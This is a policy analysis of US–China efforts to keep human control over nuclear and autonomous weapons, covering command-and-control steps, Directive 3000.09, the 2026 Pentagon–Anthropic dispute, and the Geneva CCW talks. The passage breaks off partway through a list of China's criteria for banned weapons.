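# US–China talks on AI in nuclear and autonomous weapons, and the prospects for norms on human control

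## Human control and the steps of a decision to use force

Since the mid-2010s, the United States and China have tried to agree that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and other lethal force. They have discussed this with each other and in larger forums, including the United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva and a series of summits on military AI. The best-known result came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026, most recently in Shenzhen in November.

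All these efforts are based on the idea of human control, which means that a person, not a machine, decides to use force. Few governments object to human control of nuclear weapons. But they have no consensus on how to define it or put it into practice, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Much of the difficulty is that using force takes several steps, and a person can be present at one of them and absent from the others.

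### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe a person's part in an attack in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a weapon system finds a target, selects it and fires. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes these as a scale on which the machine gains autonomy and people lose direct control from each level to the next.

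The Patriot, an American air-defense missile system, is a common example of the first arrangement. It can select targets by itself, but according to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a person has to press a "Confirm" button before it engages. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, is an example of a weapon with a person on the loop. It is a last defense against missiles seconds from impact, so in its automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires without human approval, and the crew's role is to switch it off if something looks wrong. The usual example of a weapon with a person out of the loop is the Israeli Harpy, which patrols a wide area from the air, detects enemy radars and dives into them. The last human decision is to launch the Harpy, and whoever makes it may not know which radar it will hit. Its manufacturer disputes the label and says a person is always in the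 loop when the weapon acquires a target.

These labels describe how a weapon is operated better than they describe the weapon itself. Patriot crews can also choose an automatic mode, in which their job is to stop an engagement rather than approve it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox, who says the same system may run with a human in, on or out of the loop, depending on what the operator prefers. Inspecting the hardware would reveal little about which mode was in use. Contributors to War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, have suggested dropping the loop language because it falsely implies that somebody is always watching.

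Here, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Harpy meets that definition, and so does a Phalanx in automatic mode, even with a sailor standing by. A Patriot waiting for an operator's "Confirm" does not. Other definitions use different criteria. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, Watts said that no universally agreed definition exists, that the question has become politicized and that this is unlikely to change.

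Software that recommends targets sifts images, intercepted signals and other data and produces a list of suggestions. A person picks from the list and orders an attack, often with an ordinary weapon. Formally, this always leaves a human in the loop, but how much control that person has depends on the time available, whether they can see the data behind a suggestion, and how often they reject one. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how well human reviewers do. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover such software, because the software does not carry out attacks. The distinction between recommending an attack and carrying it out matters particularly for nuclear weapons, because AI would most likely be used to advise people in a nuclear crisis.

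### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. The US Congressional Research Service lists the American system's tasks as sensing and assessing what is happening, letting decision-makers confer, and transmitting the president's orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos. The process can be divided into five steps: warning, assessment, decision, order and launch.

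Warning begins with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket motor. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed high enough. An AI system at this step would distinguish a missile plume from a fire, a space launch or a reflection. In the next step, assessment, officers judge whether the signal is real, how many missiles are coming and where they will land. Here AI could combine the satellite and radar data with intelligence reports and attach a probability to the result.

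To decide how to respond to an apparent attack, the US president would hold an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior commanders, who would give their assessment of the attack and explain the available options (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Only the president can choose. AI could draft or rank the options, predict how the adversary would respond to each, or write the summary that the president reads first. The order would then go to the crews as an authenticated message, and AI might route traffic around damaged links or watch the network for intruders. At launch, the last step, AI could revise target data or steer the missile in flight. A machine would be making the decision, in the plain sense of the words, only if software could also issue or carry out the order by itself.

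China's sequence runs through the Central Military Commission, the party body, chaired by Xi, that commands the armed forces. Outside analysts describe six stages, listed in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026): day-to-day readiness, three rising classes of preparation, a preparatory order with precise timing, and a formal order from the Commission to fire. At the highest class of preparation, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once the formal order reaches them.

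The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russian territory to the United States at around 30 minutes, and that of a missile from a submarine near the American coast at about half as long. To fire back before the incoming warheads damaged its weapons or its command system, the United States would have to complete all five steps in less time than that. Because mechanical and administrative work would take up some of that time, analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Detection and transmission take about as long wherever the missile is launched from, so a submarine attack would presumably reduce mainly the president's time to decide.

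The deadline applies only to a state that wants to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, American critics say that combining one person's sole authority with the option to launch on warning creates the greatest risk of miscalculation, while defenders of the present posture answer that a president need not take that option and that the country has forces that would survive a first strike. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that works for the US government, also note that a president can always hold back and gather more information, though in some circumstances waiting could leave the country in a graver situation. They say the time available for a decision could range from minutes to days.

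AI is attractive here mainly because deadlines are short, which is also the main reason for worry about it. Some Chinese experts are hopeful. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing which argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when they distrust each other and must guess at intentions. She also cites a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who expected AI to make early warning more reliable and misjudgment rarer. Other Chinese experts in her survey fear faster escalation and weaker deterrence. This hope for better warning is hard to test because no country has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack. Engineers would have to train and test a warning model on simulated attacks, and could not be sure how it would behave in a real one.

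It is hard to tell from outside how far this has already gone. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) conclude that AI now contributes to many command-and-control systems. They write that analysts assume it is used mainly in support work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. As they say, this is an assumption about systems that every nuclear-armed state keeps secret.

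A promise of human control can cover many or few of these steps. If it covers only the decision, a president could keep the promise while choosing, within eight minutes, among options ranked by software in response to an alarm that software had also assessed. Saalman notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further and kept a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" includes at least part of the assessment. She considers it still unclear what China means by human control.

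### The alarm of September 1983

The best-known nuclear false alarm happened at the assessment step. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the warning center south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

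Petrov reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the alarm. He also admitted that he had not been certain. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that the satellites' designers had not allowed for.

Petrov had no power to launch anything, although popular accounts sometimes describe him with a finger on the button. Those above him would have had to decide, and they might well have hesitated too. He kept them from receiving a false assessment that an officer had confirmed. A rule that reserved only the final decision for humans would have allowed a machine to do his job.

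Petrov's doubts were also sound as statistics, because even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is very rare. Take a warning system that checks the sky once an hour. Suppose that the chance of a real attack in any given hour is one in a million, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm in one quiet hour out of 10,000. (These figures are invented for the example and describe no actual system.) Over 100 million hours there would be 100 real attacks, of which the system would catch 99. There would also be about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is then

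99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. A machine that is right in 99.99% of hours is wrong in 99% of its alarms.

Better detection hardly helps, because even if the system caught every attack, the chance that an alarm is real would still be about 1%. Reducing false alarms helps more. A tenfold cut, to one in 100,000 quiet hours, would raise that chance to about 9%. Adding a second sensor that detects attacks by a different method helps most. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both would raise a false alarm in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, and an alarm from both would be real about 99 times in 100. The United States and Russia follow this approach, which specialists call dual phenomenology. Two independent methods must detect an attack before leaders authorize a launch in return.

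The calculation assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. If the second sensor repeated even a tenth of the first one's false alarms, the 99% would fall to about 9%. A single AI model that merged satellite and radar data could introduce this kind of shared error, because one flaw in the model would affect how it processed both.

The other weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which is a judgment about politics that no sensor can supply. In a severe crisis, someone might put the chance of attack at one in a thousand, and on that assumption the same alarm from the same single sensor would be real about 91% of the time. An officer who thinks war is near will reasonably believe an alarm they would have dismissed a month earlier. Software that produces a probability of attack must also contain such a figure, and a president reading the result in a hurry may not know who chose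 it.

### Arsenals and alert levels

How much of this applies to China depends on the state of its nuclear forces, which is changing. Kristensen and Korda give the following estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes warheads stored for possible use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

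| | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles at high alert, and nearly all of them are American or Russian. The figure for China, 34, is quite uncertain and rests partly on what US officials have said privately about submarine patrols. China keeps the great majority of its warheads stored separately from the missiles that would carry them.

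China's arsenal is still growing fast. It had about 290 warheads in 2019, according to Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, and China has since built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Some American officials see a drive for parity with the United States. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, interprets the buildup as a response to a change in China's main adversary, because the small force Beijing had designed against the Soviet Union no longer looked able to survive an American first strike and get past American missile defenses. Even 1,500 warheads, which the Pentagon projected for 2035 but has left out of its recent reports, would be less than half the present US stockpile.

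China's declared policy is that it will not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances", a pledge known as no first use. A government white paper repeated it in November 2025. Outsiders disagree about how reliable the pledge is. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have in the past privately reserved a right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons struck China's nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the party's rule. But Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

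The evidence on launch on warning is more substantial. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, describes work on what Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike". Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably corroborate it, which would give China the same two-sensor check that the United States and Russia use. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos. A Chinese account of a November 2021 exercise describes a missile battalion that learned an enemy strike would "kill" it in five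 minutes. Its commander had the troops launch from where they stood instead of evacuating. The account does not specify whether the unit was nuclear or conventional.

Kristensen and colleagues doubt that all this amounts to a formal change of posture. They have seen no widespread loading of the silos in commercial satellite images. The new equipment could equally serve to disperse forces and fire quickly during a crisis, without firing on a warning alone. They add that, given Xi's purges of the missile force, the leadership seems unlikely to hand over warheads in normal times. China is probably acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but there is no proof that it has adopted the practice.

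Launching on warning can be consistent with a no-first-use policy, since the enemy would have fired first. But if the warning were false, China would violate the policy by starting a nuclear war while believing it was responding to one. A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles has little opportunity to make that mistake in peacetime, because it would need time to bring the two together. If China gives up this separation, its leaders will have only a few minutes to decide, as an American president does, and will face the same temptation to use software to save time.

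### What each kind of promise binds a state to

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, and states can base one on very different foundations. One is a treaty, which binds its parties under international law. If one party breaks it, the others may be entitled to suspend their own obligations. Most arms-control treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, also required the two countries to exchange data about those forces. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Kristensen and Korda note that the public lost the official figures when it did.

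A political commitment is a public promise by governments that is not legally binding. Examples are the joint affirmation at Lima and the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States promoted and China did not join. A government that breaks such a promise damages its reputation, and others who relied on the promise may change their own conduct in response. How serious these consequences are depends a good deal on whether the wording was clear enough for anyone to show a breach.

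In a unilateral statement, a state announces its own policy without any agreed commitment in return. China's main example is its pledge of no first use of nuclear weapons. In 1974, in a case about French nuclear tests, the International Court of Justice held that such a public declaration can legally bind a state if the state intended it to. Governments seldom describe their military doctrine as legally binding, and in practice they can revise it alone.

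Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and data exchanges, differ from the rest in that they make misreading less likely without limiting weapons. A state may undertake them by treaty, by political agreement or as a one-time courtesy. In September 2024 China told the United States, France and several other countries in advance that it would fire an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific, but it did not tell Japan or the Philippines. China has a standing agreement with Russia to give notice of some launches. American officials welcomed the 2024 warning and pressed for a regular arrangement, but the Department of Defense reported that Beijing showed "no appetite" for one. The 2024 notice therefore did not oblige China to give notice of its next missile test.

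## What the American and Chinese armed forces allow and are building

Judging any new promise of human control requires knowing what the two armed forces already permit. The United States publishes its rules on autonomous weapons, but China has published no comparable rules, so accounts of Chinese practice depend on speeches, military journals, procurement records and state television.

### The American directive

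Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials, think tanks and foreign leaders often say it does. The policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, does not prohibit autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have never publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, but they have said that competitors might compel it to do so.

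Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A missile sent against a column that an operator has seen on a screen is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same missile would be autonomous if sent to search a valley for any tank of that model. For some homing missiles, only the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find just the chosen target.

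Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A 2018 US government paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and a person can exercise it before launch. A commander who sends a drone to hunt enemy radars over a stretch of sea for two hours could meet the standard without approving any individual attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision kept the "appropriate levels" wording from 2012 without clarifying it. A firmer requirement is that a weapon complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

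The directive is enforced mainly through a review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the services field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first, they check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for proof from realistic tests and evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

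Many weapons do not need this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones, as long as they select only equipment, not people, as targets. A Phalanx gun shooting at missiles would therefore be exempt. The directive also does not apply to mines or cyber weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need".

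Little is known about how often officials have conducted the review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In 2023 the Pentagon declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since demanded yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as well as notice of each waiver. These go to congressional committees, so the Chinese government might not learn anything from them.

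Two technical developments are making the directive harder to apply. One is software that commands weapons but is not part of any weapon. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which it uses for intelligence and targeting, a formal program of record. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that people still apply the directive to the drone or missile, although software of this kind increasingly selects targets and assigns weapons to them. CSIS expects such software to do this soon without a human in the loop, and would count any software agent able to do so as an autonomous weapon.

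The other is retraining. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms come to differ substantially from those officials approved. But Wood and Hamilton (2026) note in *Winning by the Rules* that models benefit from retraining on fresh battlefield data, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. Small changes in the data can also alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to interpret. They would place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review runs alongside development, and they advise against simply shortening the review.

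### The 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. He ordered the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's lead projects, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. In his memorandum, Hegseth called moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He also told officials to ensure that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

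Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not accept that term. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and allowed military uses with two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but that current models were not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, and that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military carried out.

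Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27. When it refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defense contractors. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month while the case went on, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Neither interim ruling settled what an AI company may forbid the military to do.

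No actual weapon seems to have been at stake. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz, a former head of the Pentagon office that handles policy on emerging capabilities, said Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models. He said this was one reason the Pentagon was not using them in autonomous weapons or talking about doing so. But he criticized the company for using the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because he said nobody knows what it means. OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline, published contract language that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but does not specify how much, so the clause restricts the Pentagon only as far as its own policy does.

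On June 5, Trump made the government's position in the argument general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this rule as largely a response to the Anthropic case. A supplier that wants a person to approve each attack is now unlikely to secure this by contract, and would have to persuade the government to change its own rules.

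### A directive under revision and a new command

The same memorandum ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 review as current, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since.

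Congress may write some of the rules into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would make the senior review a legal requirement and define human judgment more specifically. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets so that investigators could reconstruct an attack. Republicans on the committee accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

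The Pentagon is seeking far more money for autonomous weapons. According to CSIS, it set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programs. A memorandum of November 30, described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), aims for initial operations by October 1, 2027. The command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if legislation does not come. The mission statement quoted by DefenseScoop concerns speed, scale and cost, and does not mention human judgment. The directive still applies to the command, but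 the statement suggests that its commander will have to show results on speed, scale and cost.

### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese strategists divide modern warfare into stages. Mechanized war depended on engines and armor, and "informatized" war depends on sensors and networks. In the next stage, "intelligentized" war, AI would be used in reconnaissance, planning, command and weapons, and the side that understood the battle sooner and decided better would win. China's 2019 defense white paper described this kind of war as "on the horizon". In 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

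Chinese military authors have disagreed about how AI will change the role of commanders. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), surveyed their work in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Some expected combat to become too fast for the human mind, so that machines would have to take over much of the decision-making. One of them called this point a "singularity" on the battlefield. Others assumed that people would keep the leading role and use machines to extend it. These articles were by individual officers and researchers and did not have the force of orders.

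Chinese official statements favor human command but give few details. In March 2026, soon after the Anthropic dispute, a spokesman for China's defense ministry criticized American policy, warning against giving algorithms power over life and death and saying that the future in the film *The Terminator* could become real. China has published nothing that defines an autonomous weapon for its own forces, names the officials who must approve one or lists exceptions, and its definition in the UN talks is so narrow that few real weapons would meet it. The PLA may well have classified rules on these points, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are stricter or looser than the American ones.

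In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a PLA college had built an "AI commander" to play the supreme commander in large computer war games. They confined it to the laboratory because the Party does not allow a machine to lead troops. The principle that "the Party commands the gun" long predates AI and was meant to restrain ambitious generals, but it is also a reason to keep software subordinate. However, the Party's distrust of its own officers could lead it to give AI a larger role. Xi has long complained of commanders who cannot judge a situation or make an operational decision, and a leadership with that view might prefer a machine's advice to theirs.

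China's hardware is easier to document. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones as a group, and in 2020 it showed a truck with 48 tubes for launching attack drones. Uncrewed combat aircraft and very large undersea drones appeared at the military parade in Beijing in September 2025. The Jiutian, a large drone designed to release smaller ones in flight, first flew that December. In early 2026 state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones.

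Almost none of this shows who selects the targets. Drones can fly in formation, avoid one another and divide up a search area while a person still chooses every target. If one soldier really controls 200 drones, he cannot examine 200 targets in detail, but he might designate a single enemy formation for all of them to attack. The US would class drones used that way as semi-autonomous. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. These were sales claims about exports, so they do not establish what the drones can do or what China's own forces use.

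Procurement records and patents show what the PLA wants and what its suppliers are trying to build. In 2025 Reuters examined hundreds of them, along with research papers, and described work on robot dogs, drones that track targets with little human help, and planning software that uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could not confirm that all these products existed. Chinese specialists are often less confident than official slogans suggest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found repeated complaints about poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing. The articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, before the recent advances in AI, so the technical complaints may now be less valid. The PLA has also fought no major war since 1979 in which it could have learned how such systems fail.

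### AI in the nuclear modernizations

Both countries are also rebuilding their nuclear command systems. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the United States would spend $79 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear command, control, communications and early warning. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said that AI would help commanders handle growing amounts of data and decide faster. He added that the military must never let AI make the decision for them. Neither he nor the public budget documents specified which parts of the warning and assessment process would use AI.

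American rules on AI in nuclear decisions are also unsettled. Trump's June memorandum rescinded a 2024 Biden memorandum and its associated guidance, which had included a written ban on removing people from nuclear decisions. The new memorandum has a classified annex, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Liang, the committee did not take up Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI in nuclear targeting as well. Under the draft, software could therefore choose a nuclear missile's target if a person decided to fire the missile.

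There is no public Chinese budget and no Chinese speech like Cotton's. Chinese researchers publish on using machine learning to recognize and guide missiles, but a published paper is weak evidence that the missile force uses the method. CSIS, writing about drone-control software, observes that it is far easier to build software around modern sensors than to add it to old equipment. If the same is true of missile warning, China could adopt AI in its warning system sooner than the United States, because China is putting its satellites and radars into service now, while the United States has to fit new software to systems that have been on duty for decades.

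### Whether competition loosens control

People who expect human control to erode usually argue that if one side's machines find and strike targets in seconds, a side that waits for human approval will lose, so each will remove the approval step before the other does. American policy documents contain the first half of this argument almost word for word. Trump's memorandum justifies faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It gives no evidence for this and does not name the competitors.

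The best evidence comes from Ukraine, and it suggests that jamming and manpower matter at least as much as speed. CSIS says drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides there. Most of them depend on a radio link and are useless once the enemy jams it, and a strike by one small drone can require a crew of three to six. A drone that finds its own target solves both problems, even if it is no quicker than a human pilot. The same pressures would be severe in a war over Taiwan because of the long distances and heavy jamming. CSIS is inconsistent on how far the change has gone, first stating that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia the closest, and later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". It draws no evidence from China.

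Others argue that commanders distrust weapons they cannot direct, and will not give up control merely because the technology allows it. Officers answer for what their weapons hit, and an unpredictable machine endangers their own troops. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries had run largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, and recommended giving operators more oversight. The armed forces did look for more control after these deaths, but until then they had trusted the system.

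This kind of distrust probably protects human control best where mistakes are visible and hurt the side that makes them, as with air defenses near friendly aircraft and, above all, nuclear weapons. It is a weaker safeguard for cheap drones sent against ships or radars far from friendly forces, because a commander loses little if a drone attacks the wrong target. It also fades as weapons perform better in tests. Neither government can see how the other applies its rules, so if either believes the other has already loosened control, both could end up loosening theirs, even if that belief is wrong.

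## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014 diplomats in Geneva have looked for a rule on autonomous weapons that both the United States and China would accept. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties include both countries and Russia. The parties ban or restrict weapons only through protocols attached to the convention, each of which covers one type of weapon and binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before any army had used it. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

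### How one state can block a treaty

The parties decide by consensus, without voting. If no delegation objects to a text, the chair declares it adopted. Any one of the 128 parties can therefore block a treaty, or the agenda of a meeting to discuss one. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes this as a de facto veto that tends to produce either the lowest common denominator or nothing.

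The veto has an effect even when nobody uses it, because a chair who expects an objection will remove the disputed wording beforehand. It also hides opposition, since a government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet if it is confident that another will object.

Article 8 of the convention lets any party propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference on it if a majority of at least 18 parties agrees. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Panama suggested exploring this route, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus, so the same objection could still block it.

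The majority could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Governments that had lost patience with the CCW did this for the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but the United States, China and Russia have joined neither. Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are reluctant to leave the CCW again. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them to another forum, because the CCW brings together states with different security interests and capabilities.

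### From informal meetings to guiding principles

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene a meeting on what UN documents call lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three informal meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, held to discuss the subject, not to draft rules. A review conference in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and diplomats do much of the talking.

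The group first produced eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principle closest to human control concerns "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. A commander's decision to launch could satisfy this principle, as it could satisfy Directive 3000.09, so the United States could accept the principle without changing its own policy.

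Many states and campaigners wanted a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which a person understands, directs and can stop the use of force. The United States resisted the phrase and argued in a 2018 working paper that the important question was whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On that view, a homing missile that nobody can recall may carry out its commander's intention better than a bomb that a pilot aims by eye.

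Shortly before the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. At the conference, supporters of a treaty tried and failed to get a negotiating mandate. The experts received ten more days of meetings for 2022. At the first session in March, two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia would not accept the agenda, and the delegates had to meet informally.

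### China's definition of a banned weapon

China appeared to break with the other major powers in April 2018, when its delegation told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners added China to their list of countries in favor of a ban, but noted that it wanted to ban only the weapons' use, not their development or production. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, noticed that China's air force had published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day.

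A ban on use alone has a poor precedent. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited using chemical and biological weapons but not possessing them, and several powers built up large stocks while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. China's proposal would likewise let both China and the United States develop, test and store autonomous weapons, so each would have to rely on the other not to use them once a war had begun.

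The definition matters even more. China's 2018 position paper gave five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out a task;
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
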